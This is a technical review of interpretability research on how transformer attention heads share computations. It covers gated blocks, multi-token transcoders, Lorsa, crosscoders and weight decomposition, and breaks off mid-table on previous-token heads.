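Perhaps the most useful result from this exchange is that training still tended to produce the reversed preferences even when the heads were wide enough for the simple solution. A model may therefore split a computation that one head could have done alone, so a split in a larger model doesn't necessarily mean that the model was short of heads.

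### Undoing the split with gates

If a layer has spread its rules over shared heads, one could try to rebuild it with more heads and a penalty for sharing. In 2023, researchers attempted this with what they called gated attention blocks. A gated block takes the same input as the original attention layer and learns to produce the same output, but each head has an additional table of gates G that can shut off its attention between particular positions:

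output = Σ_h (G^h ∘ A^h) X W_OV^h

Here ∘ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. Each gate is the dot product of a small query vector and a small key vector, clipped to between 0 and 1. Unlike an ordinary head, which has to attend somewhere, a gated head can pass on nothing.

Training adds a penalty to the reconstruction error when several heads have open gates between the same two positions. The penalty is based on the gates' values raised to the power 0.6. One fully open gate counts as 1, while two half-open gates count as 2 × 0.5^0.6, or about 1.32, which favours giving each connection to one head. The researchers also fixed the size of the value and output weights, because training could otherwise have avoided the penalty by making the gates tiny and the weights huge.

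In the main test, the researchers used a model with four heads that had learned five rules, all OV-incoherent skip-trigrams. They counted a head as storing a rule if the model still ranked the right answer first after they zeroed any combination of the other heads. Single heads stored four of the rules, and the fifth needed all four heads. The researchers then trained a gated block with eight heads to imitate the layer, after which each rule was stored in a single head. They got the same result with two more trained models and with models whose weights they had set by hand to contain superposition.

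The method worked as intended in these toy models. But the gated block starts from random weights and only has to match the original's output, so it shows that a layer with one head per rule can compute the same function, not how the original layer computed it. The researchers didn't work out the mechanism in their trained models, and they noticed that it didn't seem to match the simple picture of several heads attending fully to A.

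The block also needs at least as many heads as there are rules. This is easy with five known rules, but nobody knows how many rules a layer of a language model contains. The method doesn't apply to computations spread over several layers. When a reader called it rather specifically designed for skip-trigrams, the researchers agreed that it wouldn't remove every kind of attention superposition. They left language models to future work.

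### Independent factors that share heads

The skip-trigram models do not show how heads divide the work when a task has clearly separate parts. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, studies transformers trained on sequences generated jointly by several independent hidden processes. To predict well, the model has to keep a separate running estimate for each process, or factor, and it stores these estimates in orthogonal subspaces. Because the researchers designed the processes, they can calculate exactly how each estimate should change with every new token.

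Some heads specialise in one factor, some combine with others to handle a single factor, and some contribute to several factors at once. Models sometimes have a separate head, or group of heads, for each factor, but not always. The outcome depends on the number of heads, how training unfolds and the spectrum of the process that generates the data, meaning the eigenvalues that govern how its past affects its future.

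The task leaves this much freedom because it fixes only what the heads contribute in total. In a simple case, suppose head h's OV circuit multiplies everything in factor k's subspace by a number c_hk. The amount of information about factor k that moves from position j to position i is then

Σ_h c_hk A^h_ij

If this total has to be 0.5, one head could produce it by attending with weight 0.5 and copying at full strength. So could two heads with attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2, each copying at half strength. The totals must be correct for every pair of positions and every factor, which narrows the options, but many usually remain. This is more general than the equivalence of heads with identical patterns, because here the patterns can differ.

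*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* therefore introduces a measure called effective subspace attention. It combines the heads' attention patterns with their OV circuits' effects on a given subspace to give a single number for the heads' joint contribution. The sum above is the simplest case. By this measure, the heads can together compute something precise and predictable even when each head's attention pattern looks meaningless.

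This is good evidence that separate computations don't imply separate heads, even if the model stores their results separately. But the measure can only be applied once the relevant subspaces are known. The researchers chose the factors here, whereas in a language model someone would have to find them first. SAE features might work, though their directions overlap instead of being at right angles.

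### Sharpening one head can hurt the group

A larger experiment hints at how closely heads can depend on one another. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer attention-only model to label handwritten characters. The model sees two characters with their labels, then a third to label. There are 12,800 kinds of character, each of which keeps its label throughout training, and the right label always appears in the context.

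After long training, the model solves the task with skip-trigrams of the form label … character → label. It has learned which label belongs to each character, so if that label is present, the model attends to it and copies it. The second layer has to store 12,800 of these associations in eight heads, each only eight dimensions wide.

On average, all eight heads attend mostly to the correct label, with a weight of about 0.8, but their attention can differ a lot on individual inputs. Singh and colleagues lowered the temperature of one head's softmax, which exaggerates the differences between its attention weights. This improved the head's performance on the task when it was the only one active in its layer, but often made the model worse when all the heads were active.

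They suggest that the heads hold the associations in superposition, but they call this somewhat speculative. A simpler explanation is that the heads' outputs add up, so a head that weakly favours the wrong label does little harm. Suppose one head gives the correct label 40% of its attention and the wrong label 60%, while another gives them 70% and 30%. Together they favour the correct label by 0.2. If sharpening changes the first head's split to 10% and 90%, the total favours the wrong label by 0.4. Any group of imperfect heads whose outputs add up would behave this way, whether or not they held the associations in superposition.

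Either way, the heads are tuned to work as a group, and each head's soft attention helps the group get the right answer, so a researcher would be wrong to treat an attention weight of 0.8 as a failed attempt at 1.

In the same model, the second-layer heads have different roles at different points in training, mainly because their inputs from the first layer change. Earlier in training, they worked as induction heads, which found the matching character in the context and copied its label. Later, the first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one, and the model began using skip-trigrams instead. The second layer barely changed. When Singh and colleagues combined the final second layer with first layers from earlier in training, the earlier behaviour returned.

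### Why a layer might need many small heads

Adler (2025) argues in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* that many small heads would be useful even if every token only had to attend to one place. The usual explanation for multiple heads is that a token may need to attend to several places at once.

He considers a layer that has to store a list of relations, each of which links one item to another that it should attend to. The budget is the total width of the keys, which is the number of heads h times the width d_k of each. Adler proves that storing m′ relations among m items requires a total width of at least the order of

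(m′ / d_model) · log(m² / m′)

where d_model is the width of the residual stream. Doubling the number of relations therefore roughly doubles the width required, and a narrower residual stream raises it further.

If every item has its own dimension in the stream, one head is enough to store the relations between sources and targets. Each target gets a random key of d_k entries, each +1 or −1, and each source's query is the key of its target. The correct target then scores exactly d_k, while the others typically score about √d_k, positive or negative. With 64 dimensions, the correct target scores 64 and the others about 8 in size, so the correct one is easy to pick out.

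Several heads can work better than one when embeddings are compressed, meaning that there are far more items than dimensions. The items' vectors then overlap, so every relation stored in a head adds a little noise to the scores of the others. Splitting the same total width into more heads leaves fewer relations in each, which reduces the noise. In most of his analysis, Adler takes the highest score among the heads, because adding their scores would make them equivalent to one wide head. He finds the same advantage with ordinary softmax attention, and in experiments with a one-layer transformer that uses fixed embeddings from GPT-2.

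Adler's argument explains why one head has many jobs better than it explains why several heads share a job. In his account, each relation belongs to a particular head, and a head holds many relations that need have nothing in common. He does suggest that copying an important relation into several heads could reduce noise further, which would amount to sharing. The theory also covers only where heads attend, leaving out the OV circuit, and only a single layer.

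Adler notes that his theory fits several facts about real models. GPT-3 has 96 heads in each layer, and researchers have found that they can remove many heads from trained models with little loss. These facts support the theory only weakly, because other explanations fit them too. For example, training might never have put the removable heads to good use.

### Do large language models do this?

The toy models show that attention layers can spread rules over shared heads, and that training sometimes finds such solutions. But they leave out the MLP that follows each attention layer in most language models, which makes OV-incoherent rules much easier to implement. A head can attend from B to A and write only "A has appeared". The MLP then has both facts at the same position and can predict X from the combination of A and B. The model doesn't need heads that cancel each other, so the pressure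 for this kind of superposition is probably weaker than the toy models suggest.

Adding up partial answers is easier to find in real models. In *Summing Up The Facts* (2023), Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda studied how the language model Pythia-2.8b completes prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They measured how much each head adds directly to the logits and separated the contributions by the tokens the head attends to. Some heads, which they call subject heads, attend mainly to "Colosseum" and promote facts about it, such as Italy and Rome. Relation heads attend mainly to "country" and promote many countries, whatever the subject is. Mixed heads do both. MLPs also promote countries in general.

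The model outputs "Italy" because all of these contributions support it, much as 3–4 was the only pair that both heads supported in the toy model. Most of the contributions would not be enough on their own. Subject heads even promote facts that don't answer the question. For example, one promotes "basketball" when the prompt is about which country Michael Jordan is from.

This behaviour is distributed, since several heads each contribute part of the answer, but it isn't attention superposition. Researchers can describe the roles of subject heads and relation heads separately, and nothing suggests that the model had too few heads. Many of these heads are in different layers, such as 13, 17 and 22, so researchers couldn't study them as a group within a single layer. Chughtai and colleagues used a small, handwritten set of prompts and kept only those where the right answer was among the model's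 top ten predictions, so the pattern may be less clear for facts the model predicts poorly.

Direct evidence of superposition would have to come from language models. Jermyn and colleagues say a toy model was part of the reason Anthropic made the subject a priority. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that most of the components it extracts from a trained model's query and key weights have some weight in every head, though it treats this as only weak evidence that the heads compute jointly. A more specific sign to look for, based on the OV-coherent model, is pairs of heads in the same layer that respond to the same tokens in opposite orders of preference.

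## Features spread over heads and over two layers in an 18-layer model

Jermyn and colleagues looked for evidence that an 18-layer transformer spreads features over attention heads, in work they describe as preliminary. They trained simplified replacements for attention layers and compared how many features each one needed to reproduce a layer equally well, rather than searching for particular behaviours. If far fewer features are needed when each can use several heads than when each is tied to one, the model probably spreads its behaviours over heads. The inference is indirect, because other things can also reduce the number of features needed.

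Their first stand-in was a layer with many more heads than the original, much like the gated blocks described earlier. To keep the heads simple, they penalised each one by

(‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖)^β, with β between ½ and 1

where ‖·‖ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which tends to grow with its rank. A small example shows why β has these limits. Two unrelated skip-trigrams, each with norms of 1, cost 1 + 1 = 2 in separate heads and (2 × 2)^β in a shared one. The shared head costs more if β is above ½, so the penalty favours separating them. An induction head that matches N kinds of token and moves M kinds of information costs (NM)^β as one head, but NM if one splits it into a head for every combination. If β is below 1, it is cheaper to keep it whole.

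The wide layer learned heads for particular skip-trigrams and others that seemed to do induction. But the results stayed messy and the researchers couldn't solve the training problems, so they moved on to simpler experiments that each dealt with part of the question.

### How a multi-token transcoder works

A multi-token transcoder adds a step to the ordinary kind, between reading and writing, that moves each feature's activity from one position to another. It takes in the residual stream at every position as it enters a layer, and predicts either the attention output or the whole stream after the layer. It has three parts:

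1. At each source position j, an encoder computes how active each feature is, much as in an SAE: f_a(j) = ReLU(x_j e_aᵀ + b_a), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
2. Each feature has its own fixed mix of the layer's attention patterns, A_a = Σ_h λ_ah A^h, which carries its activity to the destination: g_a(i) = Σ_j A_a(i, j) f_a(j).
3. At each destination position i, a decoder adds up the features' directions: output(i) = b + Σ_a g_a(i) d_a.

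The patterns A^h come from the original model running on the same text. The weights λ_ah, which the researchers call the feature's head loading vector, are learned and can be negative. The mix can also include a pattern in which every token attends only to itself, so that the transcoder can imitate computation that stays at one position, such as an MLP's.

If we leave out the ReLU, the constants and the self-attending pattern, the output becomes

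Σ_h A^h X (Σ_a λ_ah e_aᵀ d_a)

and the bracket stands where W_OV^h stood in the original layer. The transcoder therefore rewrites the OV matrices of all the heads as sums of the same rank-one pieces, and a feature's loading vector shows how much of its piece each head contains. The ReLU makes it possible to switch a piece off when it isn't relevant.

Jermyn and colleagues trained these transcoders with 100,000 features, many of which had clear attention patterns. One feature attends to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a list of 1s, or the first place where code breaks a repeating pattern. Many others attend positively to the current token and negatively to the one before. A single attention pattern can't do this because its weights are never negative. The researchers don't know what these features are for, but suggest they may detect changes between neighbouring tokens, as an edge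 detector does in an image.

The induction features relied mainly on heads already known to do induction, and often several of these features had nearly identical loading vectors. Other sets of features with similar loadings were also interpretable as groups. One group seemed to locate the current token within its sentence or clause, and another probably helped to predict delimiters.

The transcoder can also help show whether where a head looks and what it moves belong together in one feature. The researchers compared its features with SAE features, each sent through whichever head moved it most in a given text. The transcoder's features looked somewhat cleaner. They also trained an SAE and a single-head attention step side by side, but let only the SAE's task shape the features. These features were much harder to interpret. Except in very sparse versions with high error, they did no better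 than features that the attention step had helped shape, and sometimes did substantially worse. These results give some support to the idea of an attentional feature, which combines where a head looks with what it moves.

### Restricting each feature to one head

To test whether features use several heads, Jermyn and colleagues trained a version in which each feature could use only the head with the top weight in its loading vector. At equal error, these single-head features usually needed two to four times the L0. They also looked worse, because they more often attended between seemingly unrelated tokens. The researchers call this a "moderate update" towards attention superposition.

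The restricted version can in principle describe the layer, because any OV matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, but it needs to use more pieces at once. Suppose two heads attend to the same place and both help to copy the information that a token is "Monday". An unrestricted feature can cover both heads with loadings such as 0.5 and 0.5, whereas the restricted version needs one feature for each head. An L0 two to four times as high is therefore roughly what we would expect if a typical active feature used two to four heads.

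But this example could arise without a shortage of heads, since training may have accidentally divided the work between two heads with the same pattern. The restricted version needs extra features whether the division is accidental or reflects true superposition. So the result is good evidence that heads in a layer share computations, but much weaker evidence that the layer has more behaviours than heads.

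Part of the gap may come from the method rather than from sharing between heads. Unrestricted features can mix patterns in any proportion, so they might fit somewhat better even in a layer where every head worked independently. Learning to choose a single head is also hard, since a feature that starts on the wrong head may get little signal to switch. One could measure both effects by repeating the comparison on a layer built with one behaviour per head. Any extra L0 in that layer would come from the method, so only a gap larger than this in the original comparison would be evidence of sharing.

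### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

A multi-token transcoder reuses the original heads' attention patterns, so it cannot explain why the model attends where it does. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, describe a replacement called Lorsa that learns its own patterns. They trained it on every layer of Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B.

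Lorsa swaps a layer's heads for thousands of smaller ones and learns to predict the original layer's output from the same input. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replace the 12 heads of each layer. Each Lorsa head reads a single number from every position and writes along a single direction:

z_h(i) = Σ_j A^h_ij (x_j · v_h), output(i) = Σ_h z_h(i) o_h

The second sum includes only the heads with the largest values of z at that position, 64 in Pythia-160M and 128 in Llama. The researchers avoided small QK circuits because performance fell sharply when the circuits had fewer dimensions than the original heads. To save parameters, each group of 64 Lorsa heads in Pythia-160M shares one QK circuit, which leaves 96 different circuits per layer.

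Many known behaviours, including induction, succession and copy suppression, reappeared in a narrower form. In Llama, the researchers also found Lorsa heads for arithmetic. Given "36+62=", three heads move information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. Another three heads identify 62 in the same way. In automated tests on Pythia-160M, Lorsa heads were about as easy to interpret as SAE features. They scored higher in 6 of 24 comparisons, lower in 3 and about the same in 15.

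He and colleagues also estimated how many original heads contribute to each Lorsa head. They expressed its output as a combination of the original heads' outputs and counted how many were needed to account for more than 90% of it. In Pythia-160M, about half of the Lorsa heads needed only one original head, a quarter needed two, and a quarter needed three or more. The paper's main text says that about 25% of Lorsa heads are spread over several original heads, but this count gives about half. The 25% figure fits only if it leaves out those that need exactly two. The result also depends on the 90% threshold, since a Lorsa head that gets 85% of its output from one original head counts as spread.

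One of these shared units does induction for the word "you" and comes almost equally from heads 5.0 and 5.7. Both are induction heads, although head 5.0 contributes far more to induction overall. The two heads seem to do the same job on some of the same text, which makes the behaviour distributed but not superposition in the strict sense.

Lorsa may also exaggerate the amount of sharing. Only a fixed number of units can be active at once, so merging two similar heads into one unit makes room for another. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) proposes starting each group of Lorsa heads from the directions that one original head actively uses. This would be a useful check, because a unit could only end up spread over several heads by moving away from its single-head start.

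Another Lorsa experiment comes close to a single-head baseline. The researchers fixed Lorsa's QK circuits to those of the original heads, so each unit presumably had to use one original attention pattern. This left 12.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11.3% when Lorsa learned its circuits from a random start. This small gap could be consistent with the two- to fourfold difference in the 18-layer model, because it can take many more features to reduce an error slightly. The Lorsa experiment compares errors at a fixed number of active units, while the 18-layer result compares numbers of active features at a fixed error.

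### Behaviours cut into single directions

Both methods describe a layer with units that each write along one direction, so they split any behaviour that moves many kinds of information across several units. Lorsa has separate units for induction on "ve", on last names, on abbreviations and in Italian. Three units in the same layer of Pythia-160M are all described as "abbreviations in parentheses". Someone who examined the units one at a time could miss that many of them belong to a single operation.

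This also affects the estimates of sharing between heads. Suppose two heads share one induction behaviour, which the method splits into 500 units, while 500 other behaviours each sit in one head and get one unit each. Half of the units are then spread over two heads, but only one of the 501 behaviours is. The fraction of units spread over several heads can therefore be higher or lower than the fraction of behaviours that are.

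Jermyn and colleagues tried to recover the larger behaviours by grouping features with similar loading vectors. Features in a group attend to the same places, so they can differ only in what they move. The group sizes followed a smooth power law, with no gap between the many small groups and the fewer large ones. The researchers had expected many small groups for skip-trigrams and a few large ones for copying. They concluded that attention behaviours may form a continuum, from those that move one kind of information to those that move a large part of the residual stream.

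The size of a group is only a rough guide to how many dimensions a behaviour uses. Hundreds of overlapping features can fit into a few dozen dimensions, and a larger dictionary usually splits the same behaviour into more features. The lack of a gap might therefore reflect how the transcoder splits behaviours as much as how the model organises them.

The same problem arises in MLPs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example in which transcoders trained on MLPs turn a model's method of addition into a lookup table with a separate feature for each sum. One proposed remedy, still under development, is to describe the computation with a few larger linear maps, only some of which are active on any input. Lorsa's groups with a shared QK circuit look like units of this kind, but He and colleagues found no clear connection between the members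 of some groups. The components that *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* extracts from a model's weights are also rank one, though the method includes a way to group them.

Single directions work even less well for describing where a head attends. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention scores as a sum of rank-one terms, each pairing a query-side feature with a key-side feature. They struggled to reproduce the patterns accurately with a reasonably small number of active pairs. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many others they added. Some were quite specific, such as induction on surnames or on syllables that start with C or K. Lorsa also performs poorly with small QK circuits, so the proper unit of attention may need many dimensions on both the query and key sides.

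### One dictionary for two layers

Everything so far concerns heads in the same layer. To look for features that span layers, Jermyn and colleagues trained three SAEs on the value vectors of the 18-layer model: one on the heads of layer 4, one on those of layer 10, and a joint SAE on both. The researchers picked these layers because they contained the clearest induction heads.

To compare the joint SAE with the two separate ones, the researchers added the separate SAEs' L0s, then added their normalised errors and divided that sum by √2. The joint SAE had about half the L0 at the same error, and its normalised error was about 0.3 lower at the same L0. This held across a wide range of sparsity penalties, and they regard it as significant evidence that attention representations span layers.

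Dividing by √2 may have favoured the joint SAE. Suppose the normalised error is the share of variance that an SAE fails to explain, and that both layers' vectors vary equally. If each separate SAE leaves 20% unexplained, the two together also leave 20% unexplained, because their combined error is the average. The rule gives (0.2 + 0.2)/√2, or 0.28, which is 41% too high. It would be correct if the researchers had divided the squared error by the vectors' typical length instead of by the square of that length. Even if the error is the share of variance, the rule could explain all of a 0.3 gap only if the separate SAEs left about 72% of the variance unexplained, so the difference is probably real.

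A more serious concern is that the two layers may duplicate information. If the same information appears in both, the separate SAEs each need a feature for it, while the joint SAE needs only one. If each separate SAE has n active features and a share s of them have a counterpart in the other layer, merging the counterparts reduces the total from 2n to (2 − s)n. This halves the total only when s = 1, so complete duplication would produce the reported saving without any cooperation between the layers.

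We should expect considerable duplication, because both layers read the same residual stream. If a direction at some position encodes "the current token is Monday" and no layer in between removes it, heads in both layers can read it. Induction heads need the identity of the token they copy, so choosing two layers with clear induction heads makes overlap especially likely. Layers without such heads might show a much smaller saving.

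Value vectors, as usually defined, describe a position before attention moves any information. An SAE trained on them can therefore show that two layers have similar information available, but not that they attend to the same positions or that later layers depend on both their outputs.

The researchers became more confident that attention superposition occurs across both heads and layers. The evidence is stronger for sharing within a layer than across layers, because only the single-head comparison took account of how heads move information. The two-layer comparison covered only the information available for the heads to move.

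The joint SAE may still be the better tool, because a researcher has half as much to inspect if one feature can stand for the same information in two layers. This is a reason to record a repeated feature once, but it doesn't mean that either layer is hard to understand without the other.

### Features that persist and features formed jointly

Crosscoders, the multi-layer dictionaries mentioned earlier, raise the same question for the residual stream. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, define one by adding up encoder contributions from every layer l and then reconstructing each layer separately:

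f = ReLU(Σ_l x^l W_enc^l + b), x^l ≈ f W_dec^l + b^l

The activations f are the same for all layers, but a feature can point in a different direction in each.

They wanted such features for two reasons. First, a model may have more layers than a computation has steps, so two layers can each do part of the same step and add their partial results to the stream. Neither layer's output then contains the whole feature. Second, a feature can stay in the stream long after it first appears. In their hypothetical example, two features are each present at five layers, and a third, computed from them, is present at the last three. Separate SAEs would learn 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features, but an ideal crosscoder would learn three.

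Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream at all layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a clearly lower loss, though in large training runs it needed about twice the computation to match the SAEs' loss. Its advantage was very large when they compared its L0 with the sum of the SAEs' L0s, which they took as a sign of redundant structure across layers. A later report, which Lindsey also co-wrote, summed L0s in the same way for value vectors, but treats a similar saving as evidence for cross-layer representations in attention. Redundancy is the more cautious interpretation, and it fits both results.

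Most of the crosscoder's features were strongest at one layer and faded gradually on either side, and their directions changed substantially from layer to layer. We would expect gradual growth if several layers formed a feature together, but Lindsey and colleagues point out that one layer could also produce the whole feature and the next could amplify it. The changes in direction need not mean that layers form features together either, since MLPs seem to pass on many features along a new direction without otherwise changing them.

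The decoder weights can also make features look more spread out than they are. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured how much each crosscoder feature depends on each layer. They set one layer's input to zero, recorded the average relative change S_l in the feature's activation, and computed

functional coherence = Σ_l S_l / max_l S_l

A feature that reads from only one of eight layers scores 1, and one that reads equally from all eight scores 8. For a standard crosscoder on eight layers of Pythia-410M, the average was about 2, while the same calculation using the sizes of the decoder vectors gave more than 7. So most features helped to reconstruct nearly every layer but took their information from about two.

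Features that persist across layers would produce this difference. If a feature is present at eight layers, the crosscoder has to reconstruct it at all eight but can detect it at any one of them.

However, a high score wouldn't prove that layers form a feature jointly. Demou and colleagues raised the average score to about 4 by linking the weights for different layers and randomly hiding layers during training. Hiding layers rewards a crosscoder for reading several copies of the same persistent feature, in case one is missing. The score measures how the crosscoder detects a feature, which can differ from how the model produces it. Features that depended on more layers also weren't always more useful. Linking the weights without hiding layers left the score near 2 but gave the best results when the researchers used single features to classify text. These experiments used residual streams and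 mostly single training runs, so the numbers may not apply to attention values.

### Controls for the two-layer result

One could test how much of the joint SAE's saving comes from persistence by dividing layer 10's value vectors into two parts:

v¹⁰ = x⁴ M + r

Here x⁴ is the stream entering layer 4, and M is the linear map that best predicts layer 10's values from x⁴. The first part is information that was already present at layer 4, even if its direction has since changed. The remainder r contains what the layers in between added, along with anything a linear map can't predict.

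A researcher could then train one joint SAE on layer 4's values and x⁴ M, and another on layer 4's values and r, and compare each with separate SAEs. If only the first joint SAE saved many features, persistence would be enough to explain the original result. Repeating the test on pairs of layers without clear induction heads would show how much the choice of layers mattered.

Lindsey and colleagues tried something similar with MLPs. They trained a crosscoder to read only the stream before an MLP and reconstruct both that stream and the MLP's output. Its features fell into three distinct groups: those present only before the MLP, those present in both places, and those the MLP newly computed. An equivalent for attention could read the stream at layer 4 and reconstruct the values at both layers, which would help separate features that persist from those that appear later.

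A saving on the remainder r would still not show that layers 4 and 10 form a feature jointly. Layers 5 to 9 might compute a new feature that is active whenever an old one is, and a joint SAE would merge the two. Ruling this out requires intervening on the heads' outputs. For each shared feature, a researcher could remove layer 4's contribution, layer 10's contribution, or both, while holding layer 10's input fixed so that removing layer 4's contribution doesn't change layer 10's.

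If either contribution alone leads later layers to the same result, perhaps more weakly, the two layers are repeating each other. If they form the feature jointly, neither contribution alone should be enough to identify the right result, as in the toy model, where each head supported several pairs but both supported only one.

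## Previous-token attention divided among the heads of a layer

Multi-token transcoders and Lorsa train a new network to imitate an attention layer, but the imitation may not work the way the original does. Goodfire, an interpretability company, tries to reduce this uncertainty by decomposing the model's own weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* introduces the company's method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), and applies it to an entire small language model. In one layer of that model, a single pair of components appears to make most of the heads attend to recent tokens.

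### Taking the weights apart

VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. Each piece reads from one direction r_c and writes one vector w_c, so for an input x

x W ≈ Σ_c (x · r_c) w_c

There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. A leftover matrix makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small.

Any matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this kind. VPD searches for one in which only a few pieces are needed on any token. A second network takes the model's activations as input and assigns each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at each position. Training multiplies each piece by a number between g and 1, so a piece with importance 1 stays intact and one with importance 0 can be kept, shrunk or removed. The model's predictions should stay close to the original whichever numbers are chosen. A penalty on importance keeps the number of needed pieces low,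 and a further penalty on pieces that are important very often discourages combining two unrelated jobs in one piece.

The requirement is strict because it must hold whichever numbers are chosen. Suppose two pieces cancel each other on some token, so that removing both changes nothing but removing only one does. A method that only removed all the unimportant pieces together could treat both as unimportant, whereas VPD has to mark both as important. There are too many combinations to try them all, so training draws some at random and finds others by gradient ascent, which adjusts the numbers to do as much damage as possible. The "adversarial" in the name refers to this search.

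The rule also prevents a trivial solution in which each training example gets its own piece, which reproduces the right output for that example and has zero importance everywhere else. Such a solution would fit perfectly but reveal nothing about the model. Under VPD, it fails because pieces made for other examples may be switched back on at any time and spoil the output. The rule should also stop one behaviour from splitting into many narrow pieces, a problem that made the estimates of sharing from transcoders and Lorsa less reliable. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the usual number, the model always used about 6,500 to 7,000 of them. Transcoders trained on the same model used more features whenever more were available.

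After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. When the researchers keep only six pieces and remove all the others, the probability rises to 0.895. But if an adversary can restore the removed pieces in a harmful combination, it falls below 0.0005. A search that took the adversary into account kept 150 pieces, and the worst combinations in that search still lowered the probability to 0.443. So the six pieces can produce the answer, but the model uses many more. Circuits made of whole heads may have the same weakness, since researchers usually test them by ablating everything else at once.

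### The model and the quality of the fit

The model has four layers with six heads each. Its residual stream has 768 dimensions, and each head's queries, keys and values have 128. About 28 million of its 67 million parameters are outside the token embeddings. The researchers trained it on the Pile, then split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these ended up in use, and the model needs 205 at an average position.

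Removing unneeded pieces at random raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original had reached after 27% of its training. Keeping only the pieces with some importance raised it to 2.94, which the original had reached after about 12%. Both results are noticeably worse than the original model, though few other methods try to replace a whole model at once.

The decomposition is not robust to an adversary that searches for a harmful combination of pieces. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25 after 160 steps, by which point the predictions were ruined. The researchers don't want complete robustness, because idle pieces each add a little noise and an adversary could keep only those whose noise points in the same direction, though they think much more robustness is achievable. For now, removing a piece with zero importance rarely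 harms the model's predictions, but the piece may still have some effect.

### How pairs of pieces add up to an attention score

The layer stores the query weights of all its heads in one matrix. A query piece therefore has a single reading direction for the whole layer, and the vector it writes divides into six blocks of 128 numbers, one for each head. Key pieces work the same way. If w_c^h is the block that piece c writes for head h, multiplying queries by keys gives

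score^h(i, j) = Σ_c Σ_d (x_i · r_c)(x_j · r_d) s^h_cd(i − j)

where c runs over the query pieces and d over the key pieces. The first factor is how strongly the query piece responds at the position doing the attending, and the second is how strongly the key piece responds at the position it could attend to. The third comes from the weights alone:

s^h_cd(τ) = w_c^h R_τ (w_d^h)ᵀ

Here R_τ is the rotation through which rotary position encoding makes the score depend on the distance τ between the two tokens.

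Layer 1, the second of the four layers, uses 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, so each head's score is a sum of 720 products plus a small remainder. This decomposition resembles the expansion into pairs of features, but it splits the weights, so it doesn't depend on a dictionary of features that reconstructs the stream imperfectly. It also shows the effect of distance explicitly. Because the first two factors of each product are the same in all six heads, a researcher can follow one pair of pieces through the layer.

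A single pair can produce a preference for recent tokens. The rotation turns 64 pairs of numbers in each block at 64 fixed speeds θ_m, which makes s a sum of waves:

s(τ) = Σ_m ρ_m cos(θ_m τ + φ_m)

The sizes ρ_m and phases φ_m depend on what the two pieces write. If the waves peak together at short distances and mostly cancel at longer ones, the pair favours recent tokens. If both pieces also respond about equally to every token, this preference doesn't depend on what the tokens are.

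### The pair behind attention to recent tokens

Researchers would normally label L1H1, the second head in layer 1, a previous-token head. It puts about 60% of its attention on the token just before the current one. Several other heads in the layer also attend substantially to that token, and only L1H4 seems not to attend to it.

The query piece and key piece with the largest weights are q:316 and k:329. q:316 matters on 96.7% of tokens and k:329 on 99.8%, while most other query and key pieces in the layer matter on only a fraction. In L1H1 and several other heads, the two interact strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at longer ones.

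This is only a correlation between weights and behaviour, so the researchers intervened in two ways. First, they removed query pieces one at a time and measured each head's average attention at each distance. Removing q:316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference. Second, on individual prompts, they subtracted only the product of q:316 and k:329 from the attention scores. Attention to recent tokens again fell sharply in all the heads that had shown it.

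The subtraction is the more specific intervention, because removing q:316 also removes its interactions with other key pieces. The contrast with other query pieces is weaker evidence than it looks, because a piece that matters on few tokens can hardly change an average over all of them. Still, the two interventions together are good evidence that this pair drives attention to recent tokens in several heads.

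### What the heads bring back

Heads that attend to the same token could all copy the same information from it, perhaps as protection against noise, or each could copy something different. One head's OV circuit can read at most 128 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, so the six heads together could read all 768.

To test whether the heads collect the same information, the researchers compared the subspaces that the heads read from, giving more weight to directions along which the residual stream varies more. They left out L1H4. These subspaces overlapped about as much as those of random matrices or slightly less, and the subspaces the heads write to overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly more. So the heads seem to collect largely different information, and the researchers suggest that sharing the behaviour lets the layer move more information than a single head could. Elhage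 and colleagues gave the same reason for heads with matching attention patterns.

The researchers call these effects very weak, and the random baseline is a further reason for caution. In a 768-dimensional space, a direction in one random 128-dimensional subspace has on average only a sixth of its squared length in another. Unrelated heads would therefore also seem to read different things. Only an overlap clearly below the baseline would suggest that training had divided the stream among the heads. L1H1's overlap with some heads is clearly below it, but its overlap with L1H0 and L1H2 is about what chance would give. The comparison makes wholesale redundancy unlikely, but it is weaker evidence on whether the heads have divided up the work.

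### A second behaviour in the same heads

L1H1 puts about 40% of its attention somewhere other than the previous token. Part of this seems to come from q:316 again, this time paired with the key piece k:119, which responds to brackets, punctuation, newlines and some common words such as "the" and "and". The model needs k:119 on 16% of tokens. The researchers call this behaviour "previous syntax boundary" movement because it draws attention back to places where one stretch of text ends and another begins.

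Almost every head in the layer takes part, but at different ranges:

| Head | Attention to boundary tokens |
|---|---|
| L1H0, L1H5 | A few tokens back |
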